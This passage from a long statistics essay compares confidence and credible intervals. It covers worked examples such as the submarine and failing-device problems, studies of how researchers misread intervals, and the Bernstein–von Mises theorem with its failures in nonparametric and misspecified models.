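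The same approach scores only 0.17 when it uses the width of the most powerful interval, because that width is the same for some bubbles that are close together and some that are far apart. So the procedure that better excludes false positions gives readers less information about whether it has succeeded.

Lee's method needs a feature of the data such that the coverage, given that feature, doesn't depend on θ. He acknowledges that most real problems don't have one, and in those cases he uses the stated confidence level. For the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, he would still forecast 95% coverage after seeing a 95% interval, because its width is always the same and its location alone gives a frequentist no reason to change the forecast.

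Other frequentists don't think such intervals need fixing. Mayo (1981), in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals*, responded to a similar example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. In his example, a single observation X comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, and we know θ is at most 15. The usual two-sided 95% interval runs from X to 20X. If X is 10, the interval is 10 to 200, but we know θ is between 10 and 15, so the interval is certain to contain it. The same is true whenever X is at least 0.75.

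Mayo answers that the 95% measures "initial precision", the probability before the experiment that the procedure will give a correct interval. Seidenfeld wanted "final precision", the probability that this particular interval is correct. (Both are probabilities, not precision in the ISO sense.) Neyman's theory never included final precision, so its absence doesn't refute the theory. This is a sound defence of the theory's consistency, but people who use intervals to judge a single result want to know about that result. If the theory doesn't cover this, they need another argument for reading the width as they do.

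### Objections to the example

In a 2018 blog post, *Statistics Wars and Submarines*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that the submarine example is too artificial to count against confidence intervals, because few measurements have hard limits on both sides of the parameter and few researchers would choose a 50% confidence level, especially with lives at stake.

A higher confidence level reduces the problem. The 95% interval from the sampling distribution is x̄ ± 3.88 m. (Schimmack gets ±25.9 m by multiplying the known standard error by a t value meant for a standard error estimated from two readings.) The correct interval's coverage is 78% when the bubbles are in almost the same place and 100% when they are more than 2.24 m apart, which happens in 60% of samples. This range is much narrower than 5% to 100%, but 78% is still far below 95%. The hard limits also matter because they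 make some intervals certain to be right. Relevant subsets don't depend on such limits, though, since they also exist for Student's t intervals, which have none.

Schimmack also points out that the choice of interval makes no difference to the rescue, because all four intervals have the same midpoint and that is where the rescuers should drop the line. That is the right place, but the rescuers may also have to decide when to drop it. If the line has to land within 1 m of the hatch, the chance of success is 21% when the bubbles are 0.5 m apart and 100% when they are 9 m apart. In the first case, they might do better to wait for a third bubble. An interval that is narrower in the first case than in the second would encourage them to drop the line at the wrong time.

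He also argues that it is reasonable to apply a long-run success rate to a single case when there is no other relevant information. Many people would agree, and Lee's forecasts formalise the idea. In the submarine problem, though, the rescuers have other relevant information, because they can see how far apart the bubbles are.

Perezgonzalez (2017), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary*, accepts much of the argument but suggests that the distinction between the two kinds of interval may make no practical difference if everyone uses uninformative priors and treats intervals only as ranges of values. This is true when the two intervals have the same limits, but not for the submarine, where the prior is flat and the intervals are 4.75 m and 0.5 m wide for the same data. Morey and colleagues agree that the numbers sometimes coincide, but they insist that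 someone has to prove it for each procedure. In a comment on Schimmack's post, Perezgonzalez also argues that simulations encourage hindsight, because we can see where the hatch is and real researchers can't.

### A 90% interval of impossible values

Jaynes used a different example in a paper from the 1970s. A chemical protects a device from failure for θ hours. Once the chemical runs out, the device fails after a further random time, exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Three devices fail at 12, 14 and 16 hours, and the problem is to estimate θ.

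Each failure time has a mean of θ + 1, so the average failure time minus one hour is an unbiased estimator of θ. Here it gives 13 hours. Jaynes used its sampling distribution to obtain a 90% confidence interval of about 12.15 to 13.83 hours. But one of the devices failed at 12 hours, so θ cannot be more than 12, which rules out the estimate and every value in the interval.

The blog post *How long will my machine last?* (2023) works through the Bayesian solution. The density of one failure time x is exp(θ − x) if x is greater than θ and zero otherwise. Multiplying the three densities together gives a likelihood proportional to exp(3θ) for θ below 12 and zero above it. With a flat prior, the posterior density is

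3 exp(3(θ − 12)) for θ < 12

The density is highest at 12, so the shortest 90% credible set runs from some value L up to 12. The posterior probability below L is exp(3(L − 12)). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives L = 12 − (ln 10)/3, or 11.23 hours.

A frequentist can get the same interval by choosing a better estimator. The likelihood depends on the data only through the earliest failure, so the earliest failure is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the sample's information about θ. The time from θ to the earliest of three failures has an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, whatever θ is, and is less than 0.77 hours 90% of the time. This gives 11.23 to 12 hours again, now with 90% coverage. Jaynes knew this, and wrote that statisticians had commonly held that confidence intervals didn't need sufficient statistics. The example shows what can go wrong when they don't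 use one.

The average failure time is a poor choice because it mixes information about θ with irrelevant information about the spread of the failures. Samples grouped by spread therefore form relevant subsets. If the three failures come almost together, Jaynes's interval contains θ about 59% of the time. With a little more spread, the figure rises to about 99%, then falls as the spread grows. When the average exceeds the earliest failure by more than 1.85 hours, as it does here, the interval never contains θ. This happens in about 2.5% of samples, so roughly a quarter of the interval's misses can be identified from the data.

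Failures at 12, 14 and 16 hours are also surprising under Jaynes's model, which would give a spread at least this large less than 2% of the time. An engineer might reasonably doubt the one-hour mean. Some statisticians similarly treat an empty confidence set as a sign that the model is wrong. But an interval designed to locate θ is a confusing way to warn of this, particularly when its values look like an ordinary result.

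Using a sufficient statistic doesn't solve the submarine problem. The two bubble positions together are the sufficient statistic, and the most powerful interval uses both, but the rescuers still have to condition on the distance between the bubbles.

Empty and nearly empty intervals also occur in published methods. Morey and colleagues examined a confidence interval for ω², the share of the variation in an outcome due to differences between groups. The interval contains every effect size that neither of two one-sided tests rejects. If the group means are closer together than they would usually be with no effect, one of the tests rejects every possible effect size, including zero, and the interval is empty.

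In an example from Morey and colleagues, three groups of ten people have very similar means. The 68% confidence interval for the effect size runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks like strong evidence that the effect is tiny. A Bayesian interval with conventional priors is much wider. If the means are slightly closer together, the confidence interval is empty, and software reports it as zero. Raising the confidence level to 70% gives it a positive width again, although the data are the same. The method's developers warn that the width is "suspect" as a measure of precision when a limit is at zero. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is zero whenever the p-value is above 0.025, which is common. Morey and colleagues found several papers that reported such intervals without comment.

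Mayo's reply to Seidenfeld has the same problem. She proposes a one-sided interval from X/0.95 to 15, which gives 10.53 to 15 when X is 10 and so is not certain to contain θ. But when X is above 14.25, the lower limit exceeds 15 and the interval contains no possible values. In a footnote, she suggests reporting 15 in these cases, or the interval from the midpoint of X and 15 up to 15. Both repairs are sensible, but the original interval already had the right coverage, so the reason for repairing it comes from the observed data.

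The examples support treating coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a good confidence interval. Many frequentists would accept this and add conditions, such as using sufficient statistics or having reasonable coverage in recognisable subsets.

### How researchers read confidence intervals

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. About 12 of these, with more than 5,700 participants, covered confidence intervals.

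In an influential 2014 study, Hoekstra and colleagues gave Dutch psychology students and researchers a fictional 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants judged six statements about it, including that the mean had a 95% chance of being within those limits. All six were false under Neyman's theory, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all. More experienced participants did no better. In a later study of 1,479 scientists in China, more than 90% accepted at least one false statement.

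About 83% of future sample means fall inside an original 95% interval, though many researchers thought the figure was about 95%. It is lower because the original mean and the new one both vary. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, and a normal quantity falls within 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard deviations of its mean 83% of the time.

Readers still seem to make fewer errors with intervals than with significance tests. In studies of Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

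The high error rates partly reflect strict marking, and the designers of some tests disagree about the right answers. García-Pérez and a colleague reused the six statements and added two they considered correct, including one that the mean lay between the limits with probability 0.95. Another study marked "95% likelihood" as the best available answer. Lytsy and colleagues, following Neyman, reject both answers, although Lee would defend 95% as a forecast in many standard problems. Someone who mistakes the confidence level for the probability that the interval contains the true value will usually get a sensible number for a normal mean, but could be wrong by a factor of ten in the submarine problem.

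The surveys provide less evidence about the precision fallacy, because none of the six statements is about the width of an interval. A participant could reject all six and still assume that a narrower interval always means better knowledge. Some advocates of confidence intervals explicitly recommend reading them this way.

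## Large samples: when the two kinds of set coincide and when they do not

With few data, a confidence set and a credible set can be very different. In many ordinary problems they become almost identical as data accumulate, even for analysts with different priors. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which this happens.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Suppose an analyst has n independent observations from a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, puts the theorem in words. In a large sample, the posterior distribution of the parameter around the posterior mean is close to the sampling distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate around the truth. The posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate are also so close to each other that θ̂ can stand for either.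 For one parameter, with Fisher information I(θ0) in each observation, the two halves of the theorem are:

| | What is random | What is fixed | Approximate distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | θ | the data, and so θ̂ | √n(θ − θ̂) is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/I(θ0) |
| Sampling distribution | the data, and so θ̂ | θ0 | √n(θ̂ − θ0) is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/I(θ0) |

Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, gives the first row a precise form using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. If the data come from θ0, then

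TV(posterior of √n(θ − θ̂), N(0, 1/I(θ0))) → 0 in probability as n → ∞

where N(0, v) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Once this distance is below 0.01, the posterior probability of any set is within one percentage point of its probability under the normal distribution.

The interval θ̂ ± 1.96/√(nI(θ̂)) therefore contains about 95% of the posterior probability (first row) and covers θ0 in about 95% of repeated samples (second row). Freedman notes that Bayesians and frequentists can then use each other's sets, which helps frequentists when the posterior is easier to simulate than the sampling distribution.

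### Why the prior stops mattering

In a large sample, only parameter values within a few multiples of 1/√n of the estimate have much posterior probability. Write such a value as θ̂ + t/√n. The log-likelihood ℓ has zero slope at its peak, θ̂, so its Taylor expansion there is

ℓ(θ̂ + t/√n) = ℓ(θ̂) − ½Jt² + ℓ‴(θ̂)t³/(6n√n) + …

where J is the average curvature per observation, −ℓ″(θ̂)/n, and approaches I(θ0). The third derivative, ℓ‴, is a sum of n terms, so the cubic term is of order t³/√n and fades as n grows. The log-likelihood becomes a quadratic, which is the logarithm of a normal density.

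The prior density at θ̂ + t/√n approaches π(θ0) for every t, so the prior is almost constant over the narrow range that still matters. A constant factor cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to integrate to 1. The posterior density of t is then proportional to exp(−½I(θ0)t²), which is normal with variance 1/I(θ0).

In the version of the normal model that Sosa and colleagues work through, the prior's weight is constant and the data's weight is proportional to n. If each reading has a standard deviation of 10 and the prior has a standard deviation of 4, the prior counts for as much as 6.25 readings. It has 20% of the total weight with 25 readings and 0.25% with 2,500. The bias it causes therefore shrinks like 1/n, which is faster than the 1/√n rate at which the standard error shrinks.

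### The conditions

The prior density must be positive and continuous at the true value. If the prior rules out the true value, the posterior will also rule it out, however much data there is.

The true value must also lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge. Suppose an effect cannot be negative, its true value is zero, the estimate is normal and the prior is flat over positive values. The posterior is then a normal curve cut off at zero. An equal-tailed 95% credible interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of this posterior, so it never contains zero and its coverage is 0%. The highest-density interval contains zero in about 95.2% of samples. Neither figure changes as n grows, because the sampling distribution and the posterior narrow in proportion to each other.

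The usual proofs need a smooth likelihood. In the problems with the submarine's bubbles and the devices that fail after the chemical runs out, the likelihood drops suddenly to zero at some values of θ. In the device problem, the posterior is exponential, not normal, however many devices fail. The flat-prior credible interval still had exactly the right coverage, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

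Brunel replaces the technical smoothness conditions with the requirement that the log-likelihood for each observation and the logarithm of the prior are both concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. The log-likelihood may then have corners, as long as its average over possible observations is smooth near the truth. For example, the log density may fall in a straight line on either side of θ, so that the maximum likelihood estimate is the median. Brunel also covers priors that exclude the truth, in which case the posterior gathers around the pseudo-true value.

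Finally, the number of parameters must stay fixed, or at least small compared with the sample size. This condition causes the most trouble in modern applications.

### How fast coverage converges

The theorem is about a limit, so it doesn't show how far coverage might be from 95% in a finite sample. Hartigan showed in 1966 that for equal-tailed credible intervals in smooth models with continuous data, the difference between coverage and credibility is of order 1/n for any smooth prior. The coverage error at each end of the interval can be of order 1/√n, but the errors at the two ends mostly cancel.

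In the normal example, the prior mean is 95 and the true value is 103. The prior pulls the 95% credible interval down, so the truth lies above the interval too often and below it too rarely, and these two errors offset each other.

| Readings | Truth above the interval | Truth below the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.7% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 0.6% | 93.0% |
| 400 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 94.5% |
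| 2,500 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% |

Going from 100 readings to 400 cuts the shortfall in coverage from 2.0 points to about 0.5, but only roughly halves the excess of misses on the upper side, from 3.9 points to 1.7. Someone who needs a one-sided limit, such as the greatest load a bridge might face, therefore gets less protection from a large sample than the two-sided coverage suggests.

Hartigan was responding to *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, in which Welch and Peers (1963) looked for priors that give one-sided limits the right coverage. With a single parameter, Jeffreys's prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, reduces the one-sided coverage error to order 1/n as well. For a normal mean, the information is constant, so this prior is flat, and the credible and confidence limits agree exactly at every sample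 size.

### Ten trials

Confidence and credible intervals can differ in how often they contain the true value when the data are counts and the sample is small. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and an analyst observes ten trials. The usual asymptotic 95% confidence interval for a proportion contains 0.1 in only 65% of samples. The equal-tailed 95% credible interval from a flat prior contains it in 93%.

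Most of the difference comes from the 35% of samples with no successes. For these, the usual interval is the single point 0, as in the earlier example with 100 trials, so it misses the true value. The credible interval runs from 0.002 to 0.285 and contains it. The usual interval also misses when there are five or more successes, which happens in only 0.2% of samples. The credible interval misses when there are three or more.

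Neither part of the argument for the theorem works when there are no successes in ten trials. The log-likelihood is 10 log(1 − θ), which is highest at the edge of the range and slopes steeply down from there, so a quadratic with its peak at θ̂ approximates it poorly. The prior also still affects the estimate. A flat prior moves it from k/10 to (k + 1)/12, where k is the number of successes, as if the analyst had seen one more success and one more failure.

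Still, this result is not a general victory for credible intervals. The comparison depends on the true probability and on the number of trials:

| True probability | Usual interval, 10 trials | Credible interval, 10 trials | Usual interval, 100 trials | Credible interval, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 98% | 94% | 94% |

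With ten trials and a true probability of 0.001, the credible interval always misses, because its lower limit is never below 0.002. Its coverage averaged over the flat prior is exactly 95%, but the prior gives such small probabilities almost no weight, so that average is a poor guide for someone studying rare accidents. Neyman's exact interval avoids the problem and covers a true probability of 0.1 in about 99% of samples, but it is wider, extending to 0.31 when there are no successes.

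By 100 trials, the two intervals have almost the same coverage when the true success probability is 0.1 or 0.5, as the theorem leads us to expect. Their coverage still differs greatly at 0.001, because the convergence is pointwise, not uniform.

### Consistency for almost every truth, and for a given one

A model may have infinitely many parameters, as when the unknown is a curve, because no list of numbers of fixed length can describe every possible curve. The posterior in such a model should first be consistent, meaning that as data accumulate, nearly all of its probability ends up in any neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

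*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) compares two classic theorems about when the posterior is consistent. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild technical conditions, the posterior from any prior is consistent for every truth except those in a set to which that prior gives probability zero. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior is consistent at a particular truth if tests can eventually distinguish that truth from the distributions outside any given neighbourhood of it, and if the prior gives positive probability to the distributions within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. This divergence is the average amount by which the log density of the truth exceeds that of the alternative.

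Doob's theorem is reassuring to someone who believes the prior, but a frequentist will care more about its exception for sets of parameter values with prior probability zero. Suppose an analyst gives a success rate a uniform prior between 0 and 0.5. The theorem holds, but it guarantees nothing if the true rate is 0.7, because the prior gives probability zero to all rates above 0.5. With one parameter, the analyst can easily avoid this by using a prior with positive density everywhere. It is harder to avoid with infinitely many parameters, because a prior that seems to spread its probability widely can still give probability zero to a very large set of plausible truths.

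In the 1960s, Freedman gave a simple example of an inconsistent posterior, then proved that such failures are in one sense typical. The pairs of truth and prior that give a consistent posterior form a "meagre" set, meaning one that is negligible in a topological sense. Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for frequentist purposes in these models. Kleijn thinks this conclusion was too strong. Frequentists need a stricter condition on the prior than Doob's, and Schwartz had already found one when Freedman's result appeared.

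Schwartz's condition is not necessary for consistency. In the submarine problem, any shift in the hatch rules out some bubbles that were possible before, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two hatch positions is infinite and no continuous prior meets the condition. The posterior is still consistent. Kleijn uses a more general version of this example to motivate a weaker condition.

Consistency doesn't guarantee coverage, because a posterior can concentrate around the true value while its width shrinks faster than its distance from that value. Rosa (2026), in *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method*, makes the same point about contraction, the rate at which the posterior concentrates around the true value.

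### A prior that is too smooth

Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, worked out when this happens. Their simplest case is the Gaussian sequence model. The unknown curve is an infinite sum of waves of increasing frequency, with coefficients μ1, μ2, μ3, …. The analyst observes each coefficient with an independent normal error of variance 1/n, as if averaging n readings that each have standard deviation 1.

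A smooth curve has little high-frequency content, so its coefficients μi shrink quickly as i grows. Knapik and colleagues say the curve has smoothness β if the sum of μi²i^(2β) is finite. The analyst gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance i^(−1−2α). A larger α expresses a belief that the curve is smoother.

Each coefficient is then a separate case of the normal model with a normal prior. The data get the share

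Bi = n/(n + i^(1+2α))

of the weight, the posterior variance is 1/(n + i^(1+2α)), and the bias has size (1 − Bi)|μi|. The switch from data to prior comes at about the coefficient number J = n^(1/(1+2α)). Below J, the data dominate and the posterior variance is about 1/n. Above J, the prior dominates and the estimate is close to zero whatever the true coefficient is.

Now suppose that the prior smoothness is α = 2 but the true smoothness is β = 1, so J is n^(1/5).

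- The posterior variance, added up over all coefficients, is about J/n for those below J, and the rest add an amount of the same order. The total shrinks like n^(1/5 − 1) = n^(−4/5).
- The squared bias comes mainly from the true coefficients above J, which the estimate has wrongly set near zero. For a curve of smoothness 1, their squares can add up to about J^(−2), which is n^(−2/5).

The squared bias and the posterior variance both go to zero as n grows, so the posterior is consistent. But the ratio of squared bias to posterior variance grows like n^(2/5), so the truth lies further and further outside the credible set relative to the set's size, and coverage falls to zero.

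The table compares three priors for n = 10,000 and true coefficients μi = i^(−3/2), which are at the borderline of smoothness 1. Each credible set is a ball centered at the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the coefficients.

| Prior smoothness α | Bias | Sampling standard deviation | RMSE | Radius of the 95% credible ball | Coverage |
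|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too rough) | 0.007 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.133 | nearly 100% |
| 1 (about right) | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.060 | about 96% |
| 2 (too smooth) | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.035 | nearly 0% |

The smoothest prior gives the smallest credible ball and the least accurate estimate, whose bias is almost three times the ball's radius. With a million readings per coefficient, the bias falls to 0.040 and the radius to 0.005. The estimate is then more accurate, but the ball is more misleading about that accuracy because the bias is nearly eight times the radius.

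The rough prior leads to the opposite error, coverage that is too high. Its posterior variance is about twice the sampling variance. In so many dimensions, a posterior draw's squared distance from the posterior mean varies little, so nearly all the posterior probability lies close to the surface of a ball, and the true curve lies well inside that surface. The ball is larger than it needs to be, but at most by a modest factor.

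Knapik and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the prior is rougher than the truth, coverage tends to 100% and the ball has the right order of size. If the prior is smoother than the truth, coverage tends to zero for some true curves, but not for all, since the class also includes very smooth curves. A prior that matches the truth's smoothness gives the fastest convergence. Its coverage tends to 100% for any fixed curve in the class, but at each sample size it is low for some curves in the class. They suggest a prior slightly rougher than the truth, which loses a little accuracy but keeps a reasonable measure of uncertainty. Theorems in *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) show the same pattern for credible balls in a related problem.

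The analyst can also rescale a smooth prior by multiplying all its variances by a suitable factor that grows with n. This makes the prior behave like a rougher one and can restore the best rate of convergence. All of this advice requires some idea of how smooth the true curve is, which the analyst usually doesn't have.

### Freedman's negative result

Choosing a prior that describes the truth well does not avoid these problems. Freedman found that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails even in the most favourable case, in which the true coefficients are drawn from the prior.

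Freedman compared the Bayesian and frequentist distributions of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The Bayesian holds the data fixed and treats the coefficients as random, while the frequentist holds the coefficients fixed and treats the data as random. For the frequentist, part of the squared distance comes from bias, which doesn't vary with the data, so some of what the Bayesian counts as randomness is bias. In Freedman's leading case, where the prior variances are 1/i², the formulas in his paper give a sampling variance for the squared distance that is 7/8 of the posterior variance. The remaining eighth is the variation in squared bias from one draw of the coefficients to another.

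For a typical draw, the effect on coverage is moderate. In large samples, a 95% credible ball has coverage of about 96% if the squared bias equals its average under the prior, and about 84% if it is two standard deviations above that average. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%, as the average coverage theorem requires. But different coefficients determine the bias as n grows, so the coverage for a single truth does not converge. Freedman proved that the deviation eventually becomes arbitrarily large in both directions, so for almost every truth drawn from the prior, coverage is close to zero at some sample sizes and close to 100% at others. Very large deviations are rare at any given sample size.

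Dennis Cox had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Knapik and colleagues call it alarming, because many analysts would stop trusting the spread of the posterior if coverage were always zero. They attribute his result to oversmoothing. Curves drawn from a prior of smoothness α are always slightly rougher than α, so even a correct prior smooths its own draws a little too much.

Freedman also showed that the whole posterior and the whole sampling distribution never become close. At every sample size, some sets have probability one under the posterior and zero under the sampling distribution. For most purposes this is less serious than it sounds, because it depends on coefficients infinitely far down the list. The two distributions do merge for any fixed number of coefficients, and for some summaries of the entire list, including a squared distance that gives distant coefficients low enough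 weight.

These problems can also arise with finitely many parameters. Freedman warned that the data overwhelm the prior only if the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. When it isn't, a flat prior can be very informative about a combination of parameters. Suppose there are 1,000 coefficients, the true sum of their squares is 1, and the analyst observes each coefficient with a variance of 1/10,000. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for each coefficient has exactly 95% coverage. But the square of each observation is too high by 1/10,000 on average, and the posterior mean of the squared coefficient is higher by another 1/10,000. Over 1,000 coefficients, the posterior mean of the sum of squares is therefore too high by 0.2 on average. Its posterior standard deviation is only about 0.02, so the credible interval for the sum almost never contains the true value.

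Freedman advised that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such problems must calculate it, and that Bayesians should be cautious unless they are convinced of the fine details of their priors.

### Enlarging the credible set

One remedy is to make the credible set bigger. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) notes that the mismatch Cox and Freedman found disappears if the credibility rises towards 100% as data accumulate. The average coverage theorem helps to explain why. If the average credibility tends to 100%, so does the average coverage, and since coverage can't exceed 100%, it must be close to 100% for nearly all truths drawn from the prior. This doesn't guarantee good coverage for truths that are very unlikely under the prior.

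Kleijn's theorem applies to a given truth. The analyst calculates or simulates the posterior, constructs any type of credible set, and enlarges it by adding the points close to it. If the prior meets a condition Kleijn calls remote contiguity, the enlarged sets are asymptotic confidence sets, even in models that are neither smooth nor finite-dimensional. Roughly, the condition is that if an event is sufficiently improbable under the data distribution the prior predicts from parameter values near the truth, it must also be improbable under the truth.

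Enlarging the credible set preserves the most useful consequence of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, that a frequentist can use a Bayesian's computations. But the enlarged set no longer has the original credibility, and its coverage may be higher than necessary. In the example with the over-smooth prior, the radius would have to grow by a factor of about three with 10,000 readings and about eight with a million, so no fixed factor works at every sample size. To enlarge the set enough, the analyst needs to know something about the possible bias, as with the interval widened by a known maximum bias B.

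### Learning the smoothness from the data

Another approach is to estimate the smoothness α from the data. In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) build the credible ball from the prior with the estimated α and enlarge it by a constant factor. This ball is adaptive because it is smaller when the curve is smoother.

Such a method can't work for every curve. It fails, for example, on a curve whose coefficients shrink rapidly up to number 10, are zero from number 11 to number 100, and then include several that are each too small to see in the noise but large in total. The visible coefficients suggest a very smooth curve, so the method chooses a large α and reports a small ball. The true curve lies outside that ball because of the hidden coefficients. The data look almost the same as they would for a curve that really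 is smooth, so no analysis of the data alone could reliably tell the two apart.

Szabó and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to curves with "polished tails". From any point in the list, the sum of all the remaining squared coefficients must be at most a fixed multiple of the sum over the next stretch. This excludes curves with most of their remaining content beyond a long gap. For the remaining curves, the chosen smoothness falls between two bounds with probability tending to one, and the bounds differ by about a multiple of 1/log n. Changing the exponent of n by that much changes the size of the ball only by a constant factor, which the enlargement can compensate for.

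Another discussant (2015) explains that any adaptive method can have good coverage for only some of the curves in the model. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) extends the approach to other models under a "general polished tail" condition. Polished tails seem a reasonable assumption for many natural signals, but the assumption concerns the part of the curve that the data can't show. It plays the same role as assuming that a scale has negligible bias.

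### Where the agreement survives

Researchers often don't need the whole curve and may want only a single number, such as its average over an interval. Knapik and colleagues prove that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can hold for such a number even when it fails for the curve, provided that the number depends only weakly on the curve's high frequencies and the prior is not too smooth. An average usually qualifies, but the curve's height at one point usually doesn't.

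Theorems from 2025 and 2026 extend this agreement to new problems. Serra (2026), in *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem…*, considers a repeating signal, such as the light of a pulsating star, whose frequency and shape are both unknown. An error in the frequency puts the predicted signal increasingly out of step over time, so the standard error shrinks like n^(−3/2), where n is the length of the record. A record 100 times as long makes the estimate 1,000 times as precise. Serra proves that the posterior for the frequency becomes normal at this rate and that credible intervals become efficient confidence intervals. The proof requires the shape to be smooth enough and the prior to rule out shapes that repeat more than once per period, because the same signal could otherwise have several frequencies.

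*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (Li and Lu, 2026) treats regressions with a very large number of candidate predictors, p, of which only a few matter, using a prior that allows coefficients to be exactly zero. Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates on the right predictors and has the same normal form as if the analyst had known them in advance. The main condition is that every nonzero coefficient is large enough to detect, with a square of at least some multiple of (log p)/n, so the result doesn't cover models with many small effects. Li and Lu also distinguish a credible set's posterior probability from its coverage. A normal posterior gives the set the right posterior probability, but coverage depends on how the estimate varies from sample to sample, which needs further conditions.

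Most of these theorems describe the limit of large samples, but Rosa gives upper bounds on the distance between the posterior of a single number and its normal approximation in a finite sample. The bounds also isolate the bias from the prior, which the analyst can sometimes subtract. In the example with 1,000 coefficients and a flat prior, subtracting 0.2 from the sum of squares removes the bias and gives the credible interval about the right coverage.

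In other problems, the prior keeps its influence however much data the analyst collects. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (Lee, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) studies regressions with many weak effects and a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Its introductory example has n readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of h/√n. The mean shrinks as n grows, so a larger sample gives no more information about h. If the prior for h is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then whatever the value of n, the prior and the data get equal weight, and the 95% credible interval covers h in 78% of samples if h is 2 and in 41% if h is 3.

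In some regressions, a weighted average of many coefficients still has an approximately normal posterior, but the posterior's centre and width depend on the prior. A formula gives the coverage of the credible interval when the prior is wrong. The coverage equals the stated level if the prior matches the distribution that the true coefficients came from.

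## When the model is wrong or the data cannot settle the parameter

In large samples, credible and confidence sets usually coincide if the model is smooth, has few parameters and is correct for some value of the parameter. If the model is wrong, the credible set can have the wrong width at every sample size, and it may close in on a value other than the one of interest. Even if the model is correct, some parameter values may be impossible to distinguish using the data, in which case the credible set depends on the prior however many observations there are.

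### Pseudo-true values

Suppose the data have density g(x), and a model's density f(x; θ) does not match g for any θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real process and the model is

KL(θ) = E[log g(X)] − E[log f(X; θ)]

where E averages over the real process. The pseudo-true value, θ*, is the θ that makes this divergence smallest. Only the second term involves θ, so θ* is also the value that maximizes the average log-likelihood of an observation.

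The maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ* because it maximizes the sample version of that average. The posterior also concentrates around θ*. Its logarithm is the log prior plus n times the sample average, so the advantage of θ* over any other value grows in proportion to n, and the posterior probability far from θ* shrinks exponentially.

If the model is correct, θ* is the true value, θ0. Otherwise, θ* is a pseudo-true value that depends on both the model and the process that generated the data. Suppose waiting times have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and two analysts want to estimate the "centre" of the distribution. One fits a normal model, whose pseudo-true centre is the mean, 10 minutes. The other fits a Laplace model, whose pseudo-true centre is the median, 6.9 minutes. With enough data, both will report very narrow intervals that don't overlap. *Reproducible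 Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) calls any choice of pseudo-truth "somewhat arbitrary" because it involves implicit assumptions about the purpose of the analysis.

### The sandwich variance

Even an analyst who wants to know θ* can get the wrong width. The earlier derivation of the large-sample standard error relied on two forms of the Fisher information being equal, but they are equal only if the model is right. In general, we have to keep them separate:

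H = −E[∂² log f(X; θ)/∂θ²] and J = E[(∂ log f(X; θ)/∂θ)²], both at θ*

H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and J is the average square of its slope. Let S(θ*) be the slope for all n observations together. Its average is still zero, because θ* maximizes the average log-likelihood, but its variance is now nJ. The straight-line approximation gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ S(θ*)/(nH)

so the sampling variance is about nJ/(nH)², or J/(nH²). With several parameters, H and J are matrices and the formula becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

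The posterior's width depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic with curvature nH, so the posterior variance is about 1/(nH). Kleijn and van der Vaart proved this for wrong models in 2012, under conditions that *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The curvature measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes between parameter values in this sample, but not how far its peak would move in another sample. The posterior variance matches the peak's variance across samples if J equals H.

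### Counts that vary too much

A helpline counts its calls in each of n hours, and an analyst models the counts with a Poisson distribution, in which a single parameter θ is both the mean and the variance. But the calls come in bursts, so the real variance is four times the mean, μ. The log density of one count x and its first two derivatives are

log f(x; θ) = x log θ − θ − log x!

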